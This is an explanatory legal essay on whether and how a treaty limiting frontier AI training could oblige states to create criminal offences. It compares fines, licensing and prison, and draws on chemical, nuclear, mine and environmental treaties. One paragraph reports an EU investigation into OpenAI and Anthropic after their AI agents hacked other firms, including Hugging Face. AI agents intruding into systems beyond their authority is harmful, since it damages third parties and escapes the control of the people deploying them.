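# Making breaches of an international AI treaty a crime: how treaties oblige states to punish, and how penalties are aligned

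## How a treaty between states reaches people and companies

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union, that binds them under international law. Many treaties concern only what governments do. Others require each government to make certain conduct a crime under its own law, so that its police, prosecutors and courts deal with whoever engages in it. Treaties against chemical weapons, the bribery of foreign officials and the financing of terrorism work this way. The article that imposes this duty is called a criminalisation clause, and a treaty that exists mainly to have states outlaw and prosecute something is called a suppression convention.

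A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence would need a device of this kind, or a substitute, because private companies build most of the systems. The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). In both countries, a small number of firms make the important decisions.

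Suppose twenty states agree that nobody may train an AI model above a certain size without a licence, and a company in one of those states does it anyway. The company has not broken the treaty, because it never joined it. Its home state may have, depending on what it promised. If the state promised only not to train such models itself, it has not broken the treaty unless it directed the company's work. If it promised to forbid and punish such training by anyone, it has broken the treaty if it passed no law against the training or never enforced the law it passed. In either case, the company's engineers and executives have committed an offence only if some country's law makes the training an offence.

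### State responsibility, international crimes and national crimes

When a state breaks its own treaty obligations, the rules of state responsibility apply, which do not provide for imprisonment. Other states can bring a complaint and demand that the state stop and repair the damage. They can sometimes also take countermeasures, meaning retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful.

National politics is no defence to such a complaint. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, in Trans-Lex's text, sets the basic rules for other treaties. Article 26 requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars a party from invoking its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". If a government promises in a treaty to enact a criminal statute and its parliament votes the statute down, the state is still in breach towards the other parties.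 The only exception that Article 27 preserves is for a state whose consent to the treaty plainly violated a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties.

An international crime is conduct that international law itself makes punishable, even if national law does not. The International Criminal Court tries four such crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can try individuals but not companies, and building or training an AI system is not one of its crimes. States could in principle add an AI crime by amending the court's founding treaty, but neither the United States nor China has joined that treaty. Prosecuting the people who run frontier AI companies in an international court is therefore a long way off.

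A criminalisation clause produces an ordinary national crime that exists because a treaty required it. The treaty describes the conduct, and each state writes an offence into its own law. Its prosecutors then bring charges and its judges pass sentence under that law, quite possibly without mentioning the treaty. If a state fails to create the offence, the suspect goes free and the state answers to the other parties for its failure. The state's breach never makes a private person's conduct a crime after the fact.

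### Criminal, administrative and civil penalties

National law has more than one way of making people obey, and a treaty can require any of them or leave the choice open.

A criminal penalty requires a prosecution and a conviction. The state must prove its case to a high standard, which in English-speaking countries is beyond reasonable doubt, and must usually prove something about the defendant's state of mind. The accused has a full set of trial rights. In exchange, the state can use powers it otherwise lacks. It can imprison people, usually arrest suspects, and ask another country to extradite them. Extradition is available for people who face criminal charges or sentences, but not for people who owe a regulator money.

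A regulator imposes an administrative penalty by its own decision, without a criminal conviction, and the penalised party can normally appeal to a court. The penalty is usually a fine, but it can also be the withdrawal of a licence or an order to stop an activity, which may hurt a company that depends on one product more than a fine would. Administrative penalties tend to be quicker and easier to impose than criminal ones, and regulators use them mostly against companies.

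Civil liability, in its basic form, is between private parties. Someone who has been harmed sues for compensation or for a court order to stop the harmful conduct. The word "civil" causes some confusion across borders because American statutes also use the term "civil penalties" for money the defendant pays to the government. In much of Europe, the same payment would count as an administrative penalty.

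Since its 1976 judgment in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands*, the European Court of Human Rights has decided whether a penalty is criminal by considering the nature of the offence and the severity of the sanction, as well as the label in national law. If a state imposes very heavy punitive fines without calling the breach a crime, its regulator may therefore still have to respect fair-trial rights designed for criminal defendants.

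### Why the treaty text is rarely enough to convict anyone

Countries differ in how the treaties they join take effect in domestic law. In the United Kingdom, a treaty doesn't change anyone's rights or duties until Parliament passes an Act. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions that are clear enough to apply to individuals take effect in national law directly, and courts can enforce them. In the United States, some treaties, called "self-executing", operate as law by themselves, while others require Congress to pass legislation first.

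Even a country of the Dutch type can almost never prosecute straight from the treaty without a statute. A typical criminalisation clause is an instruction to legislatures, such as "each Party shall make it an offence to train a model above the limit". That wording gives a judge no maximum punishment and no rule on whether a careless breach counts as well as a deliberate one, or whether the guilty party is the engineer, the chief executive or the company.

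The judge would also have to apply the legality principle, the rule that nobody may be punished except under a clear law in force at the time of the act. It appears in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in many national constitutions. People must be able to know what the criminal law is, and a treaty clause instructing a parliament to create a crime does not give them that knowledge. Many constitutions add that only the legislature may create crimes. Implementing legislation, the statute a state passes to carry out a treaty, is therefore nearly indispensable everywhere for criminal penalties.

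A state can therefore sign and ratify the treaty, and attend its meetings as a full member, before its own law penalizes anyone on its territory for ignoring the treaty's limits.

### Harmonisation is not identical law

If every party writes its own offence, the offences will differ. Treaty drafters mostly accept this and aim for harmonisation, which means bringing national laws closer together without making them identical. For example, one state might punish only knowing breaches of a training limit, with up to ten years in prison, while another might also punish reckless breaches but with a maximum of six years, and both could comply with the treaty. Identical laws would require every state to adopt the same definition of recklessness and the same scale of sentences, which would mean major changes to criminal codes that developed separately over centuries.

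How closely countries' rules need to match depends on what the rules are for. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI companies can easily handle differing rules on paperwork, since the trained model stays the same in every market and only the documentation changes. Differences matter more for limits on training. A developer needs only one place to train a model, so the laxest jurisdiction with enough computing power may set the real limit for everyone.

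Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and concluded that their AI rules "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some things outright and reporting incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement generally has to wait until someone misuses the system. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

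The study leaves out the United States and China and covers all kinds of AI rules, not just criminal law, but it gives a fair idea of the starting point. If a treaty required criminal penalties for dangerous training, most of the places studied would have no existing duty on developers to attach those penalties to. Their legislatures would have to write the prohibition as well as the punishment.

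### AI treaties in December 2026

The only binding international treaty on AI is so far binding mainly in design rather than in practice. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Convention is meant to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By its second anniversary it had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China.

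Signing a treaty of this kind only signals an intention to join. A state becomes bound by ratifying. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It was still the only one to have done so in late October, when the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatures and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Even if four more ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the waiting period in Article 30 would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027.

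Some sources give higher counts of signatories. Rotenberg (2025), introducing the treaty text in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, gives thirty-seven for January 2025 by counting the EU's signature as twenty-seven states.

The Convention does not require states to make anything a crime. Its central obligation, in Article 1, is to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", graduated according to how severe and how likely the harm is. According to the official explanatory report, which is a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation of it, administrative measures can satisfy any of the Convention's references to "measures", and guidance and other steps with no legal force may also play a part. The report adds that, for private companies, the obligation does not necessarily require new legislation. Its commentary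 on Article 9, which covers accountability, lists criminal liability among the things a state's arrangements may include, along with civil liability and administrative procedures. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and leaves the decision to that party.

The Council of Europe is willing to require criminal offences by treaty. Its Convention on Cybercrime obliges parties to create several, including illegal access to computer systems. The drafters of the AI Convention deliberately chose a looser form, in which states must achieve a result but can choose how.

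States can use that freedom very differently, as the declarations they must file about private companies show. The EU will apply the Convention's principles to companies through its AI Act, a regulation that binds them directly and relies mainly on administrative fines. Norway has declared that it will apply the same principles to private actors but has not named a law. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. Under the same treaty, a company could face detailed legal duties in one territory and something much vaguer in another.

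Switzerland is taking the slower route of drafting its implementing law before it ratifies. In February 2025 its government announced that it would ratify the convention and told the Federal Office of Justice to draft a bill by the end of 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*. Two years after the signing in Vilnius, Swiss ratification was still a topic of conference discussion.

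The Convention would be poorly suited to limiting frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) even if it did call for criminal penalties. Article 3 exempts national defence and does not require parties to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A dangerous training run inside a company's data centre could fall under this research exemption.

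Treaties that would cap, license or forbid the development of frontier AI exist only as proposals. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues treated international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit as still to come, and argued that states can close gaps in their own law without waiting for it. They also report the harsher view of the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. A treaty binds any state that ratifies it, so Leicht's claim is too strong as a statement of law, but it is harder to dismiss as a prediction that Washington would not ratify. The United States signed even the permissive Council of Europe text on the day it opened for signature, but had still not ratified it more than two years later.

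## Deciding whether an AI treaty should require criminal law

The main drafts of a treaty to limit frontier AI all oblige governments to stop private companies from building it. They contain much less on penalties for companies that build it anyway, or for the people who run them. Negotiators would have to decide whether to require criminal penalties, accept fines and licence withdrawals instead, or leave the choice to each state.

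### What the treaty drafts ask of national law

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a run) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

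The limit is low enough that states that joined would be outlawing something their companies already do. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows.

Article IX of the draft requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency to "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from doing restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and sufficient to deter it, and each state must change its statutes where necessary to allow them.

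The clause does not use the word "criminal". Read literally, it fits fines better than prison, because an agency imposes the penalties. In the commentary, however, Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures, and mention that treason sometimes brings heavier punishment, though they concede that such precedents may not apply directly. In a footnote they suggest that states could explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The International Criminal Court is unlikely to try that researcher, since the draft depends on the United States and China and neither has joined the court.

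A government that wanted to do as little as possible could set up an office with the power to levy fines and argue that this was enough to comply. The draft gives no figure or minimum sentence that another party could cite to dispute this.

The clause also covers only restricted research, not oversized training runs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, obliges states in Article I to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within their borders and in Article IV to ban training runs above the limit. Neither article mentions penalties. Limiting the clause to research has some logic, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and watch, while a research project may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so deterring it depends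 more on the threat of punishment. But the gap may simply be an oversight, since the website version's drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains no penalty clause. States would prohibit civilian and military systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate developers from 10²¹ FLOP upwards. They would also take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, investigate credible threats, report suspected developers to the United Nations Security Council and protect whistleblowers. A state could comply by imposing long prison terms or by having a regulator send warning letters, as long as it could describe these measures as appropriate. The omission is a little surprising because Miotti lists the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the treaties the draft is modelled on, and that convention requires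 its parties to pass penal legislation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty. Government AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, and states would pause development of any model the institutes judged too dangerous. States would bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, but the recommendations include no penalty for a developer that ignores a pause.

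One call for a treaty explicitly includes criminal law, but it has no diplomatic weight. In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian campaign group, offered a first prize of 4,000 Australian dollars in a *Student competition for drafting a treaty*. It asked entrants for provisions on national laws criminalising the development of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence. It also asked for a ban on training models with more than 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That ban would have covered GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. Most drafting of actual offences has been in national bills in the United States and Britain.

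### Whether human rights law already requires punishment

If states already had a duty to punish dangerous AI development, it would matter less that the draft treaties don't mention criminal penalties. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law obliges states at least to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life, which appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional human rights treaties.

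Those treaties bind only states, but they require a state both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from other threats, including those from private businesses and natural disasters. A state is also responsible for dangers that start on its territory and cause harm abroad.

This step of the argument is difficult because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Extinction by a future AI system would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on cases and guidance about wider dangers. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody dies. The European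 Court has applied the duty to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, reasoning that the duty exists before any harm occurs.

*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) only partly supports the claim by Druzin and colleagues that a threat to life need not be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas ten to fifteen years away, but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government accused of neglecting AI risk could make the same defence.

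If the duty does exist, the state must have laws and administrative machinery "designed to provide effective deterrence" against threats to life, according to the case law that Druzin and colleagues cite. For dangerous activities, that includes rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. The duty would also require the state to investigate and prosecute the humans responsible if an AI system attacks people and humanity survives. Druzin and colleagues add that going ahead while knowing that the risk cannot be predicted should increase a developer's responsibility for it.

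This supports regulation well but a criminalisation clause rather poorly. Effective deterrence need not involve prison, and the courts leave states considerable freedom to choose their means. Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the form of regulation to others. Only the duty to prosecute firmly requires criminal law, and it arises after an attack, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would have to deal with a training run that has not yet hurt anyone. Much of the argument rests on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when there is a threat of serious harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states tied the principle to "cost-effective measures". A government could therefore defend licensing if it gave the same protection as criminal law at a lower cost.

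The argument is also weakest for China and the United States, where most frontier AI comes from. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not allow individuals to complain to the Committee, and no international human rights court has jurisdiction over either country. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is customary law and so binds every state. That may be so, but they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the Committee endorsed precaution in the context of environmental harm. Anyone who wants criminal penalties for AI development will therefore have to negotiate them.

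### Fines as the alternative

The European Union has the most developed system of administrative penalties for frontier developers. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, including a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no sales, and this may be less than the start-up spent on the training run.

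The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently" (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu). The grounds for a fine include breaking the substantive rules, withholding documents, giving misleading information and refusing access to a model. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, classes these as administrative fines and explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The 27 EU countries therefore share one enforcer and one scale of fines. A worldwide treaty could copy the scale, but there is no worldwide equivalent of the Commission to apply it.

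The power to fine took effect in August 2026 and may soon be tested. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked other firms. The hacked firms included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and that formal probes could open that month.

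An administrative penalty suits this sort of incident. Most hacking laws require intent, so a prosecutor would normally have to prove that someone meant the intrusion to happen. The Commission would need to show only negligence, provided that the AI Act covers the conduct. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers.

The definition of "provider" may create another gap. According to *Article 101* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A company that trained a forbidden model and kept it for its own use might therefore escape the fine, even though a treaty on training would target exactly such a company.

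### The case for making it a crime

A company can treat a fine as a business cost. Suppose the firm with €20 billion in sales expects €2 billion in profit from breaking a training limit. Even if it were certain to be caught and to pay the maximum European fine of €600 million, it would still gain €1.4 billion. If it sees a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine falls to €300 million.

Higher fines, or an order to hand over the profits or delete the model, would change that calculation for the company, but not necessarily for the people who make the decision. Shareholders bear most of a corporate fine, and the chief executive may already have collected the reward for winning the race. Raising a fine beyond everything the company owns also adds no deterrence. Prison avoids these problems because executives must serve the sentence themselves.

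Few people would need to be deterred. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the number of people critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. They quote David Luan, who then ran Amazon's general-intelligence laboratory, as saying there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model. These people can easily find other work. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to be law-abiding and gainfully employed, which seems right. An engineer whose manager orders an illegal training run has a much better reason to refuse if obeying could mean prison.

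A founder who believes that superintelligence is a year away, and that it will either save the world or make courts irrelevant, will not weigh a ten-year prison sentence the way most people would. Criminal law is more likely to deter the people the founder depends on, such as engineers, chip suppliers, lawyers and investors. Even for them, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the length of the sentence.

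Criminal investigators also have stronger tools than regulators. Police with a warrant can search homes and seize phones, and in many countries they can intercept messages if the suspected offence is serious enough. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model. Those powers work well against a company with customers in Europe, but would work badly against a few researchers hiding a project on hardware that anyone can buy.

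Criminal law also makes extradition possible. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. A regulator in the first country can fine the company but has little power over the employee. If all three countries treat the conduct as a crime, the employee can be arrested and extradited for trial.

A conviction also carries stigma. It marks conduct as wrong in a way a regulatory fine often doesn't, and it can end a career. Scher and colleagues expect that making dangerous research socially unacceptable would have a large effect. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily accepted limits on recombinant DNA experiments. But those biologists largely agreed that the danger was real, while AI researchers disagree about the danger of superintelligence. If many of them thought the law foolish, some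 would admire the people it convicted.

### The case against, and some replies

The most serious practical problem is proving an offence to the criminal standard. An offence of "building a dangerous model" would be almost impossible to prove, because nobody can yet measure danger reliably. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers consider testing models more an art than a science, and that Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

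Licensing is one way around this problem. Scholefield and colleagues discuss proposals under which a firm would need a licence to train above a compute threshold, and cloud companies would refuse service to firms without one. They also describe an argument by Miotti and Akash Wasil that developers should have to provide evidence of safety, rather than regulators having to provide evidence of danger. A regulator can refuse a licence because the evidence is inadequate. A criminal court could not convict on that basis, but it could convict someone for knowingly going ahead without the licence, which is much simpler to prove. Licensing needs a penalty of this kind anyway, since withdrawing a licence has no effect on a developer that never applied for one.

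A complex corporate prosecution can take years and a training run takes months, so the model might be finished and copied long before the verdict. This delay is a reason to add emergency powers to the treaty, but not to leave out the crime. Miotti's draft requires states to test their ability to stop a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit, and Scholefield and colleagues would have states pause dangerous projects. A court can later punish anyone who defies a stop order. Regulators can be slow too. The European inquiry into the hacking incidents had not become a formal investigation nearly two months after news of it broke.

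The worry about research is harder to answer. Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts improvements in training methods and chip design, and forbids states from assisting prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. An international body could move the boundary as the science changed. Careful scientists who risked prison for a misjudgement would avoid research near the boundary, including some that would be useful or would make AI safer. In the United States there is also a free-speech problem. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

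The draft partly addresses this objection. It leaves application-specific work such as drug discovery unrestricted, and researchers could ask the international body whether a project is prohibited. A state could go further and prosecute only people who continued after written notice that their work was prohibited. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could start with funding and publication. The objection is still stronger against a criminal ban on research than against one on large training runs, where the limit is a number and few people approach it by accident.

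Criminal liability could also discourage people from reporting mistakes. Scholefield and colleagues consider incident reporting crucial, partly because governments may not act until they see concrete harm. An engineer who discovers that a run has accidentally crossed the limit will hesitate to report it if doing so means admitting to a crime. To encourage similar reports, the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations, but the waiver does not cover crimes.

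MIRI's draft would create secure channels for reporting inadvertent discoveries, but it does not promise immunity to people who use them. It separately forbids retaliation against whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, and counts criminal action as retaliation. This clearly protects someone who exposes a colleague, but it is less clear whether it protects someone who took part in the violation. A treaty that requires criminal penalties should specify that prompt reports of honest mistakes will not lead to prosecution.

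Finally, governments might abuse the offence. A vague AI crime would make it easy to charge a dissident programmer or a foreign competitor, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian rule. Under one provision in the website version, anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Diplomats might use that assumption to judge a state's conduct, but it would be especially risky for a legislature to copy it into a criminal code, because prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

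The usual safeguards against abuse are a precise definition of the crime, an independent court and a right to refuse extradition in political cases. They are weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely. But even if the treaty left out criminal law, a repressive government could still ruin a company by withdrawing its licence, often with less scrutiny from a judge.

A treaty could meet most of these objections by keeping the mandatory crime narrow. It could cover people who knowingly train above the limit without permission, hide chips or training runs from inspectors, or defy an order to stop. Regulators could handle late reports, careless miscounts and poor security with fines and licence conditions. Scher and colleagues also see a role for incentives, citing a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Offering similar incentives to people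 who lose their jobs because of the treaty would cost less than prosecuting them.

Even a narrow requirement could keep some governments out of the treaty, because those that would accept a duty to regulate may balk at a duty to imprison. But flexibility also has drawbacks. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each party choose its own measures. Daily Sabah reported that Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer who contributed to the drafting on behalf of civil society, complained that the text had been "watered down" and questioned whether anyone could enforce it. And if one country treats a deliberate breach of a training limit as a crime while its neighbour treats it as a regulatory matter, an executive charged in the first can move to the second and will usually be safe from extradition.

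## Wording the duty to criminalise: models from earlier treaties

An AI treaty that includes even a narrow mandatory crime needs a clause obliging states to enact it in their own law. Drafters usually adapt such clauses from earlier treaties. These range from a general duty to prevent something to a list of offences that every party must put into its criminal law. A difference of two or three words can determine whether a state may comply with fines alone.

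### Duties to prohibit and prevent

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has some of the loosest wording. Article IV obliges each party to take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" anyone on its territory, or anywhere under its control, from developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. The article doesn't mention crimes, penalties or even legislation. According to *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the necessary measures depend on each party's circumstances and legal system.

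The word "prevent" gives the clause some force, because a government that bans biological weapons but ignores a private laboratory making them has failed to prevent their production. But until such a laboratory is discovered, another party that thinks the ban is too weak has to argue about which measures were "necessary", and the treaty sets no standard for deciding this.

Article IV also omits transfer from the acts that states must stop private people from committing, although a separate article forbids states themselves to transfer biological weapons. A review conference, at which the parties periodically assess the treaty, later asked them to prohibit and prevent breaches of any provision, including the ban on transfers. MIRI's draft AI agreement has a similar gap, because its duty to impose penalties covers research but not oversized training runs.

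The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a little more demanding. Article III requires each party to "prohibit natural and legal persons" from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, so the ban must cover companies as well as individuals. *Article III*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains that the clause does not specifically require penal legislation. The negotiators understood it to require penalties, but each state could choose whether criminal, civil or administrative ones best suited its legal system.

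The CTBTO, the organisation set up to run the treaty, expects more. According to its *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2026), national measures "normally entail" a criminal law that reproduces the treaty's basic prohibition, along with offences of attempt, preparation and complicity. The guide is only illustrative, so the negotiators' understanding is better evidence of what the treaty requires. The guide is more useful as evidence of what states do, and it reports that their laws have generally treated breaches as very serious offences.

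Governments could pass strict laws against nuclear explosions because no company depends on them for income. Some very large companies do depend on training AI models, and they would lobby for fines in any parliament that could choose between a fine and a criminal offence. An AI treaty that copied Article III of the test-ban treaty would therefore probably produce weaker national laws than the test ban has.

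The same commentary points out another weakness of a duty to prevent. Under Article I of the test ban, a state breaches that duty only when an explosion takes place. Under an equivalent duty in an AI treaty, other parties could not complain of a breach until an illegal training run took place. A separate duty to legislate allows them to object to a missing statute before anyone has done anything dangerous. The test ban's duty to legislate has never bound any state, because the treaty was still not in force in April 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

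### Duties to punish, by any means

Older environmental treaties usually require states to punish violations without specifying the type of penalty. Article 4 of MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, prohibits violations and provides that "sanctions shall be established" for them. The state whose flag a ship flies must have sanctions that apply wherever the violation occurs, and a fine on the shipowner is enough. Far fewer states would join a treaty that required them to make every such breach a crime, but because MARPOL lets them choose the sanction, the duty can cover every requirement in the convention, including the keeping of record books.

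CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, even gives states some choice over which conduct to punish. Article VIII requires parties to "penalize trade in, or possession of" illegally traded specimens, "or both", and to provide for confiscating the specimens or returning them to the country of export. Confiscation would be valuable in an AI treaty because a developer could otherwise pay its fine and keep the forbidden model. MIRI's draft allows its governing council to make a state give up AI hardware after a violation, but it doesn't require states to seize chips or delete models when a company is at fault.

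The Basel Convention of 1989, on shipments of hazardous waste, comes closer to criminal law but does not expressly require states to create a criminal offence. In Article 4, the parties "consider" that illegal traffic in waste "is criminal". Article 9 then requires each of them to introduce legislation to "prevent and punish" it. A government that relied on heavy administrative fines could argue that "consider" only expresses an opinion and that its fines count as punishment. Critics could reply that a state cannot sincerely consider something criminal and then decline to make it a crime. Both readings are reasonable, and this ambiguity is convenient for diplomats but does not help prosecutors.

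The Basel Convention's definition of illegal traffic is a better model than its penalty clause. Traffic is illegal if, for example, the exporter did not notify the countries concerned, did not obtain their consent or obtained it by fraud. A prosecutor has to prove a failure of this kind, but not that the shipment hurt anyone. An offence of training a large model without a licence would likewise not require proof of harm.

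### Penal legislation and penal sanctions

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires states to use criminal penalties. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures* reproduces, obliges each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything that the convention forbids to a state, "including enacting penal legislation". A state that relies only on regulatory fines therefore does not comply. Each state still sets the sentence, decides whether recklessness is enough for guilt and chooses whether to prosecute companies or only the people who run them.

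The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, regards this duty as closely linked to the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose is a material breach, and other parties can in some circumstances respond by suspending the treaty. A state that never passes the required criminal statute may therefore be risking that response.

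Article VII requires each state to make it a crime for anyone else to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, so it needs no list of crimes. This saves a great deal of drafting and suits a treaty whose main rules are bans, but it would suit some parts of MIRI's agreement better than others. The parties to that agreement would promise not to conduct training runs above the limit and not to use deliberate concealment against one another's satellites and other surveillance. A clause modelled on Article VII would make it a crime for private people to do either.

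The same parties would promise to accept inspectors at large data centres. A parliament can't extend that promise to companies as simply as it could a prohibition, so an executive who lied to an inspector might commit no treaty crime. But breaching the ban on assisting prohibited research, which covers teaching and publishing, would automatically become a crime, and few American legislators would vote for that.

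The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 words the duty slightly differently. Its Article 9 requires each party to take "all appropriate" measures against banned activities, "including the imposition of penal sanctions". Article 5 of the nuclear ban treaty reuses the phrase (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017).

The mine treaty's duty to impose sanctions goes further than the chemical treaty's duty to enact legislation. A state that had an excellent statute but never charged an obvious offender would find it harder to defend itself under the mine treaty than under the chemical one. The word "appropriate" weakens the duty somewhat, because a government can always claim that prosecution was not appropriate in a particular case.

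The treaty text doesn't specify which activities need a criminal penalty. The ICRC's *Article 9 National Measures* (2006), a checklist for governments, infers that all of them do: using, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring, developing and producing mines, and helping or encouraging others to do so. It adds that prosecution must be possible in peace as well as in war. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to adopt national implementation measures* interprets "persons" in the nuclear treaty as including companies. These interpretations are sensible, but they come from organisations that want strong laws, and a reluctant government could dispute them.

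In the draft scheme for its nuclear weapons bill, the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs implemented the treaty's requirement for "penal sanctions" with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A maximum of a few years would also have satisfied the treaty's wording.

Strong wording was easy for Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons industry to upset. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and neither the United States nor China has joined the mine treaty. They stayed out because they wanted to keep the weapons, and the penalty clauses probably made no difference. Even so, neither treaty is proof that the United States and China would accept a duty to impose penal sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much better evidence, because both countries ratified it in 1997.

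### Lists of offences

Other treaties define the crimes themselves. The amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) covers nuclear material in peaceful use. Article 7 lists eleven intentional acts, including stealing the material, moving it across a border without lawful authority, attacking a nuclear facility and organising others to do these things. Each act "shall be made a punishable offence" in national law. If a thief flees to another member state, much the same act should be a crime there.

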